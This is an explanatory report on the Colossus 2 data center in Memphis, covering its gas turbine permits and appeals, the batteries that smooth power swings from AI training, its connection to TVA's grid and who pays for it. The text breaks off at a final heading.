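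The appeal went first to the board that had issued the permit. The board held an evidentiary hearing, which resembles a trial with witnesses, on November 9 and 10, and upheld its decision (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). A summary in The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* says the regulator "ruled in favor of itself" after two days of testimony.

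The Permit Board had voted unanimously in March, so it was unlikely to reverse itself eight months later, and its decision not to is weak evidence that the modeling was sound. A judge would be more independent, and Mississippi law lets opponents appeal the board's decisions to a chancery court, a state court that hears cases without a jury.

The appeal is separate from the federal lawsuit over the temporary turbines. In that case, a judge ruled on October 30 that SpaceX had likely violated the state's air regulations, according to The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed*.

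### Construction so far

Construction has been slower than the company planned. Cleanview found none of the 41 turbines in place in mid-May 2026, two months after the vote. In the July agreement, the state blamed "supply chain challenges" for delays to some of the turbines.

By November 3, the company had installed eight converted jet engines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. These are almost certainly the eight PE6000s, since the number and description match. Their combined rating is 400 MW, more than twice the 182 MW that MZX Tech expects from all 14 SMT-130s. Once the new units are running reliably, the company should be able to retire the SMT-130s by their December 31 deadline without losing power overall. It would still have 33 Titans to finish, with a combined rating of about 840 MW.

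The Tom's Hardware article reports a 25% higher limit only for volatile organic compounds, a group of carbon-based gases that includes formaldehyde. Its headline is misleading because it says the permits allow a "25 percent higher limit for pollutants". The article doesn't give a higher limit for NOx, particulates or carbon monoxide, although it mentions environmentalists' concern about carbon monoxide.

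The article also leaves out what the limit is 25% higher than. The most natural reading is that the PE6000s have a looser limit than the other turbines in the same permit. If so, the higher limit would raise the plant's total allowed emissions of volatile organic compounds by only about 8%, because the eight units have 32% of the capacity. This assumes that all the turbines run equally hard. Such a difference in limits would not be unusual, because some turbine designs burn their fuel less completely than others. The higher limit would matter most to the people living closest to the plant, who already complain that the permit underestimates formaldehyde.

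### Gas supply

Based on the greenhouse gas estimate, the plant would burn roughly 103 million MMBtu of natural gas a year at full output. A cubic foot of gas contains a little over 1,000 British thermal units, so this is about 99 billion cubic feet a year, or 270 million cubic feet a day. That is about as much as 1.5 million average American homes with gas service use. The plant would burn less whenever turbines were idle or under repair.

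Only a high-pressure transmission pipeline can deliver gas on this scale. The old Duke Energy plant burned gas too, and Cleanview notes that TVA has a gas plant nearby, so the area had large gas lines long before MZX Tech arrived.

The plant still depends on a continuous flow of gas. A coal plant can keep weeks of fuel on site, but gas is bulky, so power plants rarely store much of it. Extra turbines protect the data center if one machine fails, but not if the pipeline fails, because all 41 permanent turbines and the temporary ones burn gas.

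### The Doosan order

In late 2025, xAI also bought five much larger turbines, DGT6-300H S2 units from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. Each produces about 380 MW, roughly as much as 23 Titan 130s, and together they produce 1,900 MW. Cleanview reports that Musk confirmed the order on X.

Cleanview includes the order in its profile of the Memphis complex but does not name a site for the turbines. They are not part of the 41-turbine plant or covered by its permit. Adding them at Southaven would raise permanent capacity to more than 3.1 GW and would almost certainly require another PSD review. The state would then have to consider a plant two and a half times as large, in an area where opponents are already demanding offsets for the 41-turbine plant.

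The sudden loss of a 380 MW turbine would also be far more serious for a private network of this size than the loss of a small one, and the company would need a large battery, spare turbines or a strong grid connection to cover it. Power companies usually build turbines this big into combined-cycle plants, which would add to the delay. The turbines would make more sense at a new site designed around them, or at Southaven much later, than as a quick replacement for the temporary fleet. For now, there is no good reason to count the 1,900 MW toward Colossus 2's power supply.

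## What do the batteries do?

The batteries at Colossus 2 smooth out rapid swings in demand, keep the computers running when a turbine fails, store energy at one time of day for use at another, and let the site stop drawing on the public grid for a few hours when TVA asks. xAI needed the smoothing from the start because AI training causes these swings, which gas turbines handle badly.

### Why demand swings

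A training run divides its work among thousands of GPUs. In each step, every GPU processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model should change. The GPUs then exchange and combine their results so that they all start the next step with the same updated model. None can start early, so one slow component slows the whole run (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and much less while it waits for data. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at about 80% within milliseconds for Nvidia's H100 chip, and estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. Demand also plunges when a training run crashes or pauses to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) measured a machine training GPT-2, a small language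 model from 2019. At each checkpoint, the machine's current fell from its peak to near idle within a few AC cycles.

Dips in power demand coincide during AI training, whereas in an ordinary cloud data center they average out because millions of unrelated jobs rise and fall at different times. Tesla, which Musk also runs, told a working group of the Texas grid operator in its slides *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025) that demand during training can fall by up to 90%, with slow variations taking one to ten seconds and fast ones repeating 5 to 30 times a second. The slides quote Musk as saying in August 2024 that the first Colossus had power shifts of 10 to 20 MW several times a second.

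If all 450 MW of computing equipment at Colossus 2's Tulane Road site worked on one job and its demand fell by 80%, the drop would be 360 MW. That is a worst case, because fans and network switches keep running and the GPUs don't all work on the same job. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) finds that inference, which means answering users' questions, doesn't cause swings in demand like those from training. Renting GPUs to Anthropic may therefore have made the site's demand steadier, depending on how much training Anthropic does there.

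### Why turbines can't keep up

A turbine changes its output by burning more or less gas. Operators have to limit how fast it does this, because a sudden rush of fuel can overheat the blades and a sudden cut can put out the flame. Jensen and colleagues give 10 to 20 MW a minute as the rate for a fast gas turbine. If all 69 turbines at Southaven in July 2026 had changed their output at that rate together, they would have needed 16 to 31 seconds to follow a 360 MW change, and the GPUs could have finished several more steps in that time.

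In the meantime, the difference goes into or comes out of the spinning machines. When demand falls, the generators meet less resistance and speed up, which raises the frequency of the current. When demand rises, they slow down. For a sudden imbalance, the frequency starts to change at this rate:

rate of change = (power imbalance × 60 Hz) ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds a spinning machine could supply its full rated output from its stored energy. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 MW of turbines are running and H is 2 seconds. A sudden 360 MW drop in demand would then raise the frequency at 5.4 Hz per second. The frequency would leave the acceptable range in the United States, which Jensen and colleagues give as 59.9 to 60.1 Hz, in about a fiftieth of a second.

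The same drop would barely affect a public grid with hundreds of times as much spinning machinery, but Colossus 2 had no such grid to draw on for its first ten months.

The voltage also jumps when demand disappears and sags when it returns, because the regulator that adjusts each generator's magnetic field to suit the load takes a moment to respond. According to *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025), a 10% swing can burn out motors, trip circuit breakers and crash electronics.

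Regular swings in power demand can also build up through resonance if they repeat at a frequency at which the generators naturally oscillate. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, analyzes power readings from a large training job. Most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). The paper warns that generators in the same plant can start oscillating against each other at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, which is within that range. This is a concern for a private network with dozens of turbines at one site.

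Turbine shafts can also twist back and forth at their own natural frequencies. Choukse and colleagues put these frequencies at about 7 Hz and above. The slow power swings in their data are mostly below that range, but Tesla's "fast" variations reach it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that the frequency of the swings stays roughly constant during a training run but changes between runs. A plant that handles one model well could therefore have trouble with the next.

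Limited evidence suggests that this happened in Memphis. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that gas turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that the company installed batteries to reduce the strain. *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) quotes a speaker in a CNBC documentary who says the data center "was blowing out a lot of the natural gas turbines". Both accounts appear to concern Colossus 1.

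In a Tesla test on more than 25 MW of AI load, a generator's output and frequency varied widely when the Megapack batteries were off, and its bearings shifted. Tesla sells the batteries, so it has an interest in this result, but there is no physical reason to expect a different one.

### How a battery smooths the load

A Megapack holds lithium-ion cells, which produce direct current, and inverters, which convert it to alternating current and back. An inverter does this with electronic switches that open and close thousands of times a second. It has no heavy rotor to speed up or slow down, so it can go from charging to discharging within milliseconds.

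The battery connects to the same network as the turbines and the computers. It absorbs the unused power when the GPUs pause and returns it when they start again, so the turbines can run at close to the average load.

The simplest way to control a battery is to measure the load and send the battery instructions, but this takes time. A load that swings ten times a second reverses direction every 50 milliseconds. If the control system took 50 milliseconds to respond, the battery would charge when it should discharge and make the swings worse.

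Tesla therefore combines measurement with "grid-forming" control, in which the inverter maintains a steady voltage wave, much as a generator does. When the GPUs suddenly draw more current, some of it flows from the battery before any controller has measured the change. The turbines still supply a share, which depends on the electrical impedance between each source and the load. Tesla says its method removes at least 70% of the fast variation. A 70% reduction would still leave the turbines to handle 108 MW of a 360 MW swing, so a site this large probably needs other measures.

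Smoothing takes a lot of power but very little energy. Suppose demand switches between 450 MW and 90 MW every half second, with an average of 270 MW. The battery has to supply 180 MW for half a second and then absorb the same amount:

180 MW × 0.5 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour = 0.025 MWh

That is less than 1% of what one Megapack can store, but delivering the power would take 90 Megapacks at 2 MW each. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment on a recording with large dips every 22 seconds. Even if demand alternated that slowly, with 11 seconds at each level, the battery would need to store only about 0.55 MWh. Smoothing could justify 100 to 200 Megapacks at Tulane Road, far fewer than the company has installed.

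The small amount of energy also helps explain conflicting claims about how long these batteries last. Malik reports that operators have had to replace some smoothing batteries within months or even weeks. Tesla predicts more than 20 years for a Megapack but only about one year for the five-minute backup batteries common in data centers. Both could be right, since the same swing uses a much larger part of a small battery's charge. But Tesla's 20-year figure comes from modeling, and AI training loads of this size are only a few years old.

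### Other ways to smooth it

A company can also reduce the power swings before they leave the building, most cheaply by giving idle GPUs pointless calculations to do. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly, which monitors each GPU and starts multiplying matrices when activity drops. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a simpler version that runs all the time but does less when the GPU has real work. This version can add nearly 800 watts to the power draw of a GPU whose normal limit is 1,020 watts.

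Nvidia's GB200 hardware has a similar function. The operator sets a minimum power level, and the chip burns enough electricity to stay above it. Storage in the computer racks avoids this waste. EasyRider, a Stanford design proposed by Jensen and colleagues, combines a filter for the fastest changes in power with a small battery for slower ones.

| Method | Reported result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
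| Firefly | Slows training by less than 5% | Wastes energy, and a fault can crash the training run |
| Always-on dummy work | Removes the training pulses, with less than 3% effect on performance | Wastes energy |
| Minimum power level in the GPU | Uses 10.5% more energy in a simulation with a 90% floor | Still allows swings of about 20% of the GPU's rated power |
| EasyRider | Spreads an 80% drop over 30 seconds or more in a 10 kW prototype | Needs new hardware at every rack or row |
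| Megapacks | Remove at least 70% of fast variation, according to Tesla | Leave the wiring inside the building exposed to the swings |

Wasting energy is especially costly for a company that is short of power. If the 10.5% overhead applied to all the computing equipment at Tulane Road, it would use about 47 MW. That power could bring in roughly $500 million a year, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI computing earns. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a 2024 price range of $38 million to $80 million for a 100 MW battery that can run for two hours. At those prices, 180 MW of batteries for smoothing would have a one-time cost of $68 million to $144 million.

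Nvidia's feature may also wear out. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says such built-in smoothing lasts one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, who include Nvidia employees, call the expected lifespan "reasonable" compared with a GPU's typical five years, but add that it has yet to be tested in real training jobs.

Choukse and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues both favor storage in the racks over one large battery for the site. A site battery lets power swings pass through all the equipment between the racks and the substation, and if it fails, the whole site loses its protection. These arguments are good when a data center only needs smoothing. But a small battery in a rack can't run the building for four hours, and most of the storage at Colossus 2 seems to be meant to supply power for about that long.

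### When a turbine or the grid fails

If a turbine fails, the batteries can replace its output immediately while operators start another turbine or raise the output of those already running. NVIDIA says generators can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand. Replacing a 30 MW turbine for the full 90 minutes would take 45 MWh, or the charge of about a dozen Megapacks.

A failure of the whole plant is much harder for the batteries to cover. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a smaller data center in Virginia that lost its on-site gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel generators. Over 24 hours, even a 5.9 GWh battery, the highest figure for Colossus 2, could supply an average of only about 246 MW, while the computing equipment at Tulane Road and Macrohardrr draws about 700 MW.

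Now that the site is connected to TVA's network, the battery can also help with disturbances on the public grid. When a tree or an animal touches a power line, the voltage can dip for a fraction of a second over a wide area. Data centers protect their computers from these dips by switching them to backup batteries, which suddenly removes a large load from the grid. In July 2024, a line fault in Virginia caused data centers drawing about 1.5 GW to disconnect this way.

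Tesla says Megapacks can start charging about 30 milliseconds after the voltage recovers. They then draw roughly as much power as the computers had been drawing, so the grid's load stays steady while the data center switches back. This mainly benefits the utility and its other customers.

### Moving energy between hours

The turbines have the most power to spare on cool nights, when the data center also needs less cooling. The company can store the surplus in batteries and use it the next day. If the turbines had 100 MW to spare for eight hours and the batteries lost 10% of the energy, they could return 180 MW for four hours in the afternoon. The batteries can't make up for a shortage that lasts all day, because there would be no surplus to charge them.

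Charging the battery from gas turbines burns slightly more gas overall, because the battery loses some of the energy. Riley Trettel, a SpaceXAI developer, told TVA's board on August 20, 2026, that the battery was not yet connected to TVA's grid. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) found no public evidence by mid-September that the battery had reduced the use of generators at Southaven. The November connection lets the company also charge the battery with grid power at night.

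### Leaving the grid for four hours

According to Novaknown's summary of Canary Media's reporting, Colossus 2 has to be able to disconnect from TVA's system for up to four hours when the utility asks. The batteries and on-site generators would power the data center during that time.

Utilities have to build enough power plants and lines for the busiest hours of the year, usually during heat waves or cold snaps, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. A large customer that can stop drawing grid power at the peak may therefore fit on a grid that otherwise has no room for it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite a Duke University study of US power systems, which found that the Texas grid alone could accept at least 6.5 GW of new load without upgrades if the new customers cut back for 20 to 90 hours a year.

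xAI had already used this argument at Colossus 1. The Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) says the company installed 150 MW of Megapacks there to ride through outages and periods of high demand on the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues consider this flexibility key to how quickly that site got grid power, 150 MW of it less than a year after the request.

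Replacing a gigawatt of grid power at Colossus 2 for four hours would take 4 GWh of battery storage if the turbines supplied none of it. Canary Media's July count of 720 Megapacks implies about 2.8 GWh, enough to supply 700 MW for four hours. The 5.9 GWh being installed in November would cover the whole gigawatt, with 1.9 GWh left over.

That reserve matters because energy the company uses to meet a request from TVA is no longer available if a turbine fails an hour later. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say utilities typically warn of a possible peak a day ahead but identify the likely hours only about three hours in advance, so the battery has to be nearly full already. Afterward, the company has to recharge it while still running the data center. Restoring 4 GWh in eight hours would require 500 MW on top of the normal load, not counting losses.

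### How many Megapacks are there?

The battery has grown quickly, and no one has published a full specification. An early delivery brought 168 Megapacks to Colossus 2, according to Teslarati's *xAI receives more Tesla Megapacks for Colossus 2*. Later figures describe a much larger installation:

| Date | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 11, 2026 | 720 Megapacks, about 2.8 GWh | Canary Media's count from a satellite image, with the energy estimated from the Megapack model |
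| August 20, 2026 | 3.3 GWh | Trettel's statement to TVA's board |
| Later in the summer | 2,000 MW | MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowan |
| November 3, 2026 | 1,377 Megapacks, about 5.9 GWh | SemiAnalysis, for equipment that the company was installing |

Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) give the November figure in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and expect more to come. Novaknown regards the summer figures as competing claims, but a battery still under construction would also explain the three energy figures.

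The 1,377 units hold 5.9 GWh in total, or about 4.3 MWh each. That is between the capacities of the Megapack 2 XL (a little over 3.9 MWh) and the newer Megapack 3 (about 5 MWh), so the site probably has both. If the first 720 were all Megapack 2 XLs, the other 657 would average about 4.7 MWh, which suggests most of the later deliveries were Megapack 3s.

Fully charged, 5.9 GWh would last about six hours at one gigawatt, provided the inverters can deliver that much power. The batteries' power rating is less certain than their storage capacity because Tesla has sold versions of the Megapack with similar storage but different power. Estimates for the 720 units therefore range from 720 MW to 1.4 GW. The Megapacks at Colossus 1 seem to be a lower-power version, since Teslarati counts about 156 of them for 150 MW. If the 1,377 units at Colossus 2 average 1 MW each, they can deliver nearly 1.4 GW.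 McGowan's figure of 2,000 MW would require a mix of higher-power and lower-power units, or it may include other equipment on the company's side of the meter.

xAI was already advertising the battery's size before any of these counts. In March 2026, according to Basenor's *xAI Building 1.2GW Power Plant to Run Its AI Supercomputer*, the company said it was expanding "the world's largest Megapack installation" and would have enough backup power for the entire city of Memphis. Without a duration, the comparison with the city means little.

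Canary Media reports that company and utility executives called the battery the nation's largest. Edwards & Sanborn, a solar and storage project in California, can store 3,287 MWh. The July count at Colossus 2 was below that, Trettel's August figure was almost the same, and the November figure is about 80% higher. Measured by storage capacity, the executives' claim was premature in July but should be true once everything in the November count is working.

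### What the batteries cost

Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (November 2025) reported that xAI would install more than $375 million worth of Megapacks at Colossus 2. Cleanview puts xAI's 2025 Megapack purchases from Tesla at $430 million. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some batteries twice.

Neither amount is enough for the whole installation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the 2024 price of a four-hour, 100 MW battery at $76 million to $157 million, or about $190 to $390 per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, $430 million would buy 1.1 to 2.3 GWh, and 5.9 GWh would cost $1.1 billion to $2.3 billion. SpaceXAI may have paid less, because battery prices have fallen and it buys in bulk. Tesla reported a lower average Megapack price in the second quarter of 2026. Even so, the company probably bought most of the battery in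 2026.

The whole battery would cost about one to two months of Anthropic's original rent. That is expensive for backup power, but the battery can also protect xAI's turbines, and the four-hour arrangement strengthens xAI's case for a grid connection.

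## How is Colossus 2 connected to the public grid, and who pays?

Colossus 2 connected to TVA's transmission network at the end of November 2026, through lines and transformers that SpaceXAI agreed to build. Its owner buys electricity directly from TVA at a new rate for data centers. TVA says the rate will stop households from subsidizing data centers, but TVA's board approved the rate and the supply agreement without publishing the details outsiders would need to check that claim.

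### What it takes to connect a very large load

A company that wants a lot of electricity first submits a formal request saying how much power it needs, where and by when. MLGW classes a load of 5 MW or more as a "large electric load". For these loads, both MLGW and TVA require a system impact study, which the customer pays for, according to MLGW's public update on xAI (2025).

Engineers do the study by adding the new load to a computer model of the network and simulating the hottest and coldest hours of the year. They look for lines that would overheat and places where the voltage would sag. Then they repeat the simulation with one piece of equipment out of service at a time, because the grid has to survive any single failure. If they find a weak point, the utility has to strengthen it or offer the customer less power. MLGW's chief executive, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the amount available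 to xAI "a physics problem, not a political problem".

Connecting a customer that has its own power plant requires more study. According to MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), new generators have to go through the same process as large loads before they connect to the grid. Turbines that run in parallel with the grid add to the current that flows into a short circuit, and the circuit breakers have to be able to interrupt that larger current. A company can avoid much of this by running some of its computers on grid power and others on turbines, and keeping the two systems separate. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI runs its turbines in parallel with the grid or keeps them separate.

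Besides strong lines, TVA needs enough power plants, including some in reserve in case others fail. With a 20% reserve, a round figure for illustration, a new customer that must always be able to draw a full gigawatt adds 1.2 GW to the capacity TVA needs. A customer that can stop drawing power from the grid at peak times may add very little.

The physical connection usually includes a new substation, with circuit breakers, meters and transformers, and a line from there to the existing network. Customers often pay for equipment that serves only them. Who should pay to reinforce the wider network is more contentious, since everyone uses it.

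The service contract sets the price, the length of the agreement and the maximum power the customer may draw. A data center fills up gradually, so its contract normally includes a schedule for raising that maximum, called a ramp. The contract may also require a minimum payment, charge a fee for leaving early, or let the utility temporarily order the customer to use less power, which is called curtailment.

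### Why a gigawatt calls for 500 kilovolts

Musk said the new link runs at "half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts (kV). That is about 36 times the output voltage of a typical turbine generator and more than 4,000 times the voltage of an American wall socket.

Large power systems carry alternating current on sets of three wires. Leaving out small corrections, the current in each wire is:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

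Since losses grow with the square of the current, the choice of voltage makes an enormous difference at this scale:

| Voltage | Where power companies use it | Current for 1 GW | Heat lost in the same wires, compared with 500 kV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 kV | Generator output | 41,800 amperes | about 1,300 times as much |
| 161 kV | Regional transmission lines | 3,590 amperes | about 10 times as much |
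| 500 kV | The largest transmission lines | 1,155 amperes | the same |

TVA uses 500 kV for its biggest lines and 161 kV for most of the rest of its transmission network. A 161 kV line typically carries a few hundred megawatts, so a gigawatt would need several of them, while one 500 kV line can carry more than a gigawatt. Higher voltages cost more because they need taller towers, wider clearances and much larger transformers.

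A developer that wanted only 100 or 200 MW would normally choose 161 kV, so if Musk's description of the voltage is right, SpaceXAI has probably built for at least several hundred megawatts. But TVA may have agreed to sell less power than the line can carry.

### From a 260 MW request to a direct contract

xAI had earlier requested 300 MW for Colossus 1, in two steps of 150 MW. The existing substation could supply only 8 MW of the first 150 MW, so xAI paid for a new substation to deliver the other 142 MW, and for upgrades to the transmission system. According to LPM, TVA also required xAI to cut its demand at peak times. MLGW later confirmed that it had signed an agreement with TVA and xAI requiring this.

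MLGW expected to deliver the second 150 MW by December 2025. But in August 2026 it was still supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and the Tulane Road site combined, according to a *Commercial Appeal* report cited by Voltgrid News. The second 150 MW had apparently not arrived, at least not through MLGW.

Tulane Road looked like a good place for a much larger connection. In its May 2025 update, MLGW noted "a very large TVA/MLGW substation" just west of the building and a TVA gas plant just across the state border. xAI first asked for 260 MW, then discussed options up to 1.1 GW with MLGW and promised a final request. MLGW said it had studied none of these options and would not start until it received that request, so Cleanview's account of MLGW studying them is wrong.

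Supplying 1.1 GW, the top of the range, would have been a huge step for the city's utility, MLGW, because it equals nearly 40% of the system's usual summer demand. 512 Pixels' *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power* quotes a Daily Memphian report that puts that demand at 2,800 to 3,000 MW and the utility's highest demand ever at about 3,500 MW. In the Daily Memphian's *XAI's second data center could use enough electricity to power 40% of Memphis*, Samuel Hardiman (2025) reported that nobody expected to deliver that much power soon.

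Expectations had fallen further three months later, when MLGW's chief executive said that the utility would provide no more than a small amount of power and that TVA might not provide a lot either (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*).

The TVA board approved a much larger supply on August 20, 2026. Dan Pratt of TVA told the *Commercial Appeal* that MZX Tech would be a direct customer and pay the new data-center rate, and that SpaceXAI would build the transmission lines and transformers. TVA sells most of its electricity through more than 150 local utilities, but it also sells directly to some large industrial sites. The direct contract means MLGW doesn't have to buy and deliver up to a third more power for one customer. But it doesn't protect Memphis households from the costs, because MLGW still buys their electricity from TVA at wholesale rates.

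Musk announced the link only 101 days after the board's vote. New transformers for a 500 kV connection commonly take two years or more to arrive, so SpaceXAI must have ordered them long before the vote or found existing ones. TVA had presumably finished most of its studies before the vote too. The nearby substation may have saved time by keeping the new line short.

### What TVA has confirmed

TVA has confirmed that the site has been connected to its grid, but the figures for the voltage and the amount of power come from Musk's November 29 post on X.

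| Detail | What is public | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to TVA's grid | Made by November 30, 2026 | TVA |
| Approved supply | More than 100 MW | TVA's board; the *Commercial Appeal* identified the customer |
| Builder of the lines and transformers | SpaceXAI | TVA's Dan Pratt |
| Voltage | 500 kV | Musk |
| Power available | "almost a gigawatt" | Musk |
| Curtailment | Up to four hours at TVA's request | Canary Media |
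| Contracted maximum and ramp | Not disclosed when the board voted | |

The board's approval neither supports nor contradicts Musk's figure, although Voltgrid News calls the approved load "much smaller" than that figure. Any supply above 100 MW needs the board's approval, and the agenda item was titled "Load Greater than 100 megawatts," which could cover 101 MW or 1,000 MW.

Musk's wording could also mean that the equipment can carry almost a gigawatt but the contract allows only part of that in the first year. At the August meeting, TVA's board updated its policy for customers above 100 MW so that the timing of new connections would depend on TVA's own capacity and plans, according to the Nashville Scene. A gradual increase in power would fit that policy and would explain how TVA could accept such a large customer so soon after MLGW had expected little grid power for the site.

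The four-hour curtailment, which the Megapacks and on-site generators would cover, is the most important condition known so far. Its value to TVA depends on undisclosed details, including how much notice TVA must give and how many times a year it may request a curtailment. Four hours is enough for a typical summer evening peak, but a severe cold spell can last much longer. In December 2022, a winter storm forced TVA to order rolling blackouts for the first time in its history, and on the second day they lasted more than five hours.

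### The data-center rate

Until this year, TVA put data centers in the same price category as factories. TVA says its industrial rates are lower than those paid by 90% of the customers of the 100 largest US utilities.

The new rate took effect on October 1, 2026, the first day of TVA's fiscal year. According to WTVC (2026), a Chattanooga television station, TVA expects it to raise data centers' bills by about 10% on average, in steps over three fiscal years. Tom Rice, TVA's chief financial officer, said the utility had based the rate on what it costs to serve data centers. Data centers drawing more than 5 MW also pay a "capacity commitment charge". Existing factories above 5 MW can sign contracts to keep their current rate structure for a time.

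For SpaceXAI, a 10% increase is small. Suppose TVA delivers a steady gigawatt at $60 per megawatt-hour, a round figure for illustration:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 per MWh ≈ $526 million a year

Ten percent of that is about $53 million, which is less than a day and a half of the rent in Anthropic's original contract. An increase this small won't lead an AI company to use less electricity, so its main purpose must be to cover TVA's costs.

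But SpaceXAI's increase could be well above the average. TVA describes the 10% as "all-in", which suggests it includes the capacity charge for a typical data center. Hardiman reported in *TVA hikes electric rates on Memphis data centers* that SpaceXAI's Memphis operations and others "must pay far more to access the broader electric grid". WFAE's *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026) mentions a new upfront cost for large customers.

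Capacity charges generally make a customer pay for the power it has reserved, even when it uses less. If TVA's charge works this way, it matters more at Colossus 2 than at an ordinary data center, because SpaceXAI has its own turbines and can draw much less than it reserves. Suppose the company reserves 1,000 MW but usually draws 300 MW. TVA still needs enough lines and power plants to supply the full amount in case the turbines fail. If TVA charged only for electricity used, other customers would pay for most of that capacity.

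Existing and "in-flight" data centers get the three-year phase-in, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *TVA's Data Center Rate* (2026). MZX Tech won approval on the same day as the rate, so it may count as in-flight. If it does, the phase-in would save it roughly $53 million in total over the first two years, assuming the rate phases in by equal steps and the company draws a constant gigawatt.

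### How costs could still reach other customers

SpaceXAI has agreed to build its own lines and transformers, so TVA's other customers won't have to pay for them. The larger risk is that those customers will help pay for the power plants TVA builds to serve data centers, because new plants usually cost more than old ones that customers have already largely paid for.

Suppose TVA's existing plants cost customers $100 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, and new plants cost $200. A data center takes 1,000 MW, and TVA builds 1,200 MW to serve it with a 20% reserve. The new plants cost $240 million a year. If the data center pays 10% more than the old rate, it contributes $110 million a year. Other customers cover the remaining $130 million, or about $13 a year for each of the 10 million people TVA serves.

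Other customers' bills could instead fall if the data center stops drawing grid power whenever capacity is tight, because TVA then doesn't need the new plants and the same $110 million helps pay for existing ones. These prices are invented, but the example shows why a 10% increase is hard to judge by itself. It could be too much for a flexible customer and far too little for one that needs firm power at all times.

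A large new load can also raise other customers' bills through fuel costs. When demand rises, a utility runs plants that would otherwise be idle, usually its less efficient ones. TVA adjusts bills every month for fuel costs, so customers can pay more even if their own use hasn't changed. Critics make a similar point about coal. TVA has delayed closing several coal plants, citing growing demand as one reason, but old coal plants are expensive to maintain, according to WFAE.

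A power plant can also outlast the customer it was built for. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy gives the example of equipment with a 50-year life that serves a data center for five years, leaving other customers to pay for the remaining 45. If TVA spent $2 billion on a plant and recovered the money evenly over 40 years, it would still have $1.75 billion to recover after five years, excluding interest.

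Colossus 2 carries more of this risk than a typical factory. Anthropic's original contract runs only to May 2029 and could end much sooner. SpaceXAI could also keep the data center running without buying power from TVA once its permanent turbines are running. TVA plans to bring a new 1.5 GW gas plant online by 2032, according to *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026). Plants that TVA orders today may open after Colossus 2's current computing contracts expire.

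If only SpaceXAI runs into trouble, another data center might take over the unused power, and nobody would lose much. TVA had 11 GW of requests from data centers, according to the Nashville public radio station WPLN. But if demand for AI computing falls everywhere, many of those projects would disappear too, leaving fewer customers to take the power.

TVA has overestimated demand before. It planned 17 nuclear reactors to meet growth that never came, canceled eight of them in the early 1980s, and left its customers to pay for the unfinished work.

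A utility can protect itself with long contracts, minimum payments and exit fees. Ohio regulators approved a tariff in 2025 that requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. TVA's capacity commitment charge might provide similar protection, depending on how long the commitment lasts.

### The forecast behind the spending

TVA estimates in its long-term plan, which the board approved at the same August meeting, that the region will need 11 to 32 GW of additional generating capacity by 2040. A gigawatt for Colossus 2 would be 9% of the low estimate and 3% of the high one. The range is wide because TVA doesn't know how many data centers will be built in the region.

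WPLN notes that the effect on bills depends on how accurate these forecasts are and how TVA chooses to meet demand. If TVA builds for 32 GW and the region needs only 11, customers pay for idle plants. Building for 11 GW carries the opposite risk, since TVA may then have to buy expensive power from neighboring utilities or make new customers wait. Requests for power are a poor guide to future demand because developers often ask several utilities before choosing one site.

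Even current data center demand is uncertain. WPLN puts it at 10% of TVA's total load last year, while Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026) cites a TVA figure of 18% of industrial load. Both could be right only if industry used more than half of TVA's electricity, so the two sources probably count data centers differently. US Department of Energy data cited by the Nashville Scene puts data centers in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, at 1,000 MW or more. In August, MLGW was supplying SpaceXAI's two sites with less than 160 MW, so their grid power can't have made up most of that total.

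TVA plans to spend more than $13 billion through September 2029. It is building 4,120 MW of new capacity and evaluating another 3,000 MW. The total also includes more than $1 billion a year for existing plants and transmission lines, so the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy goes too far when it describes the spending, which it puts at $13.5 billion, as money to meet load growth, mostly from data centers. Subtracting $3 billion for upkeep still leaves about $10 billion, and how TVA divides that among its customers will affect bills for decades.

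### Can anyone check the rate?

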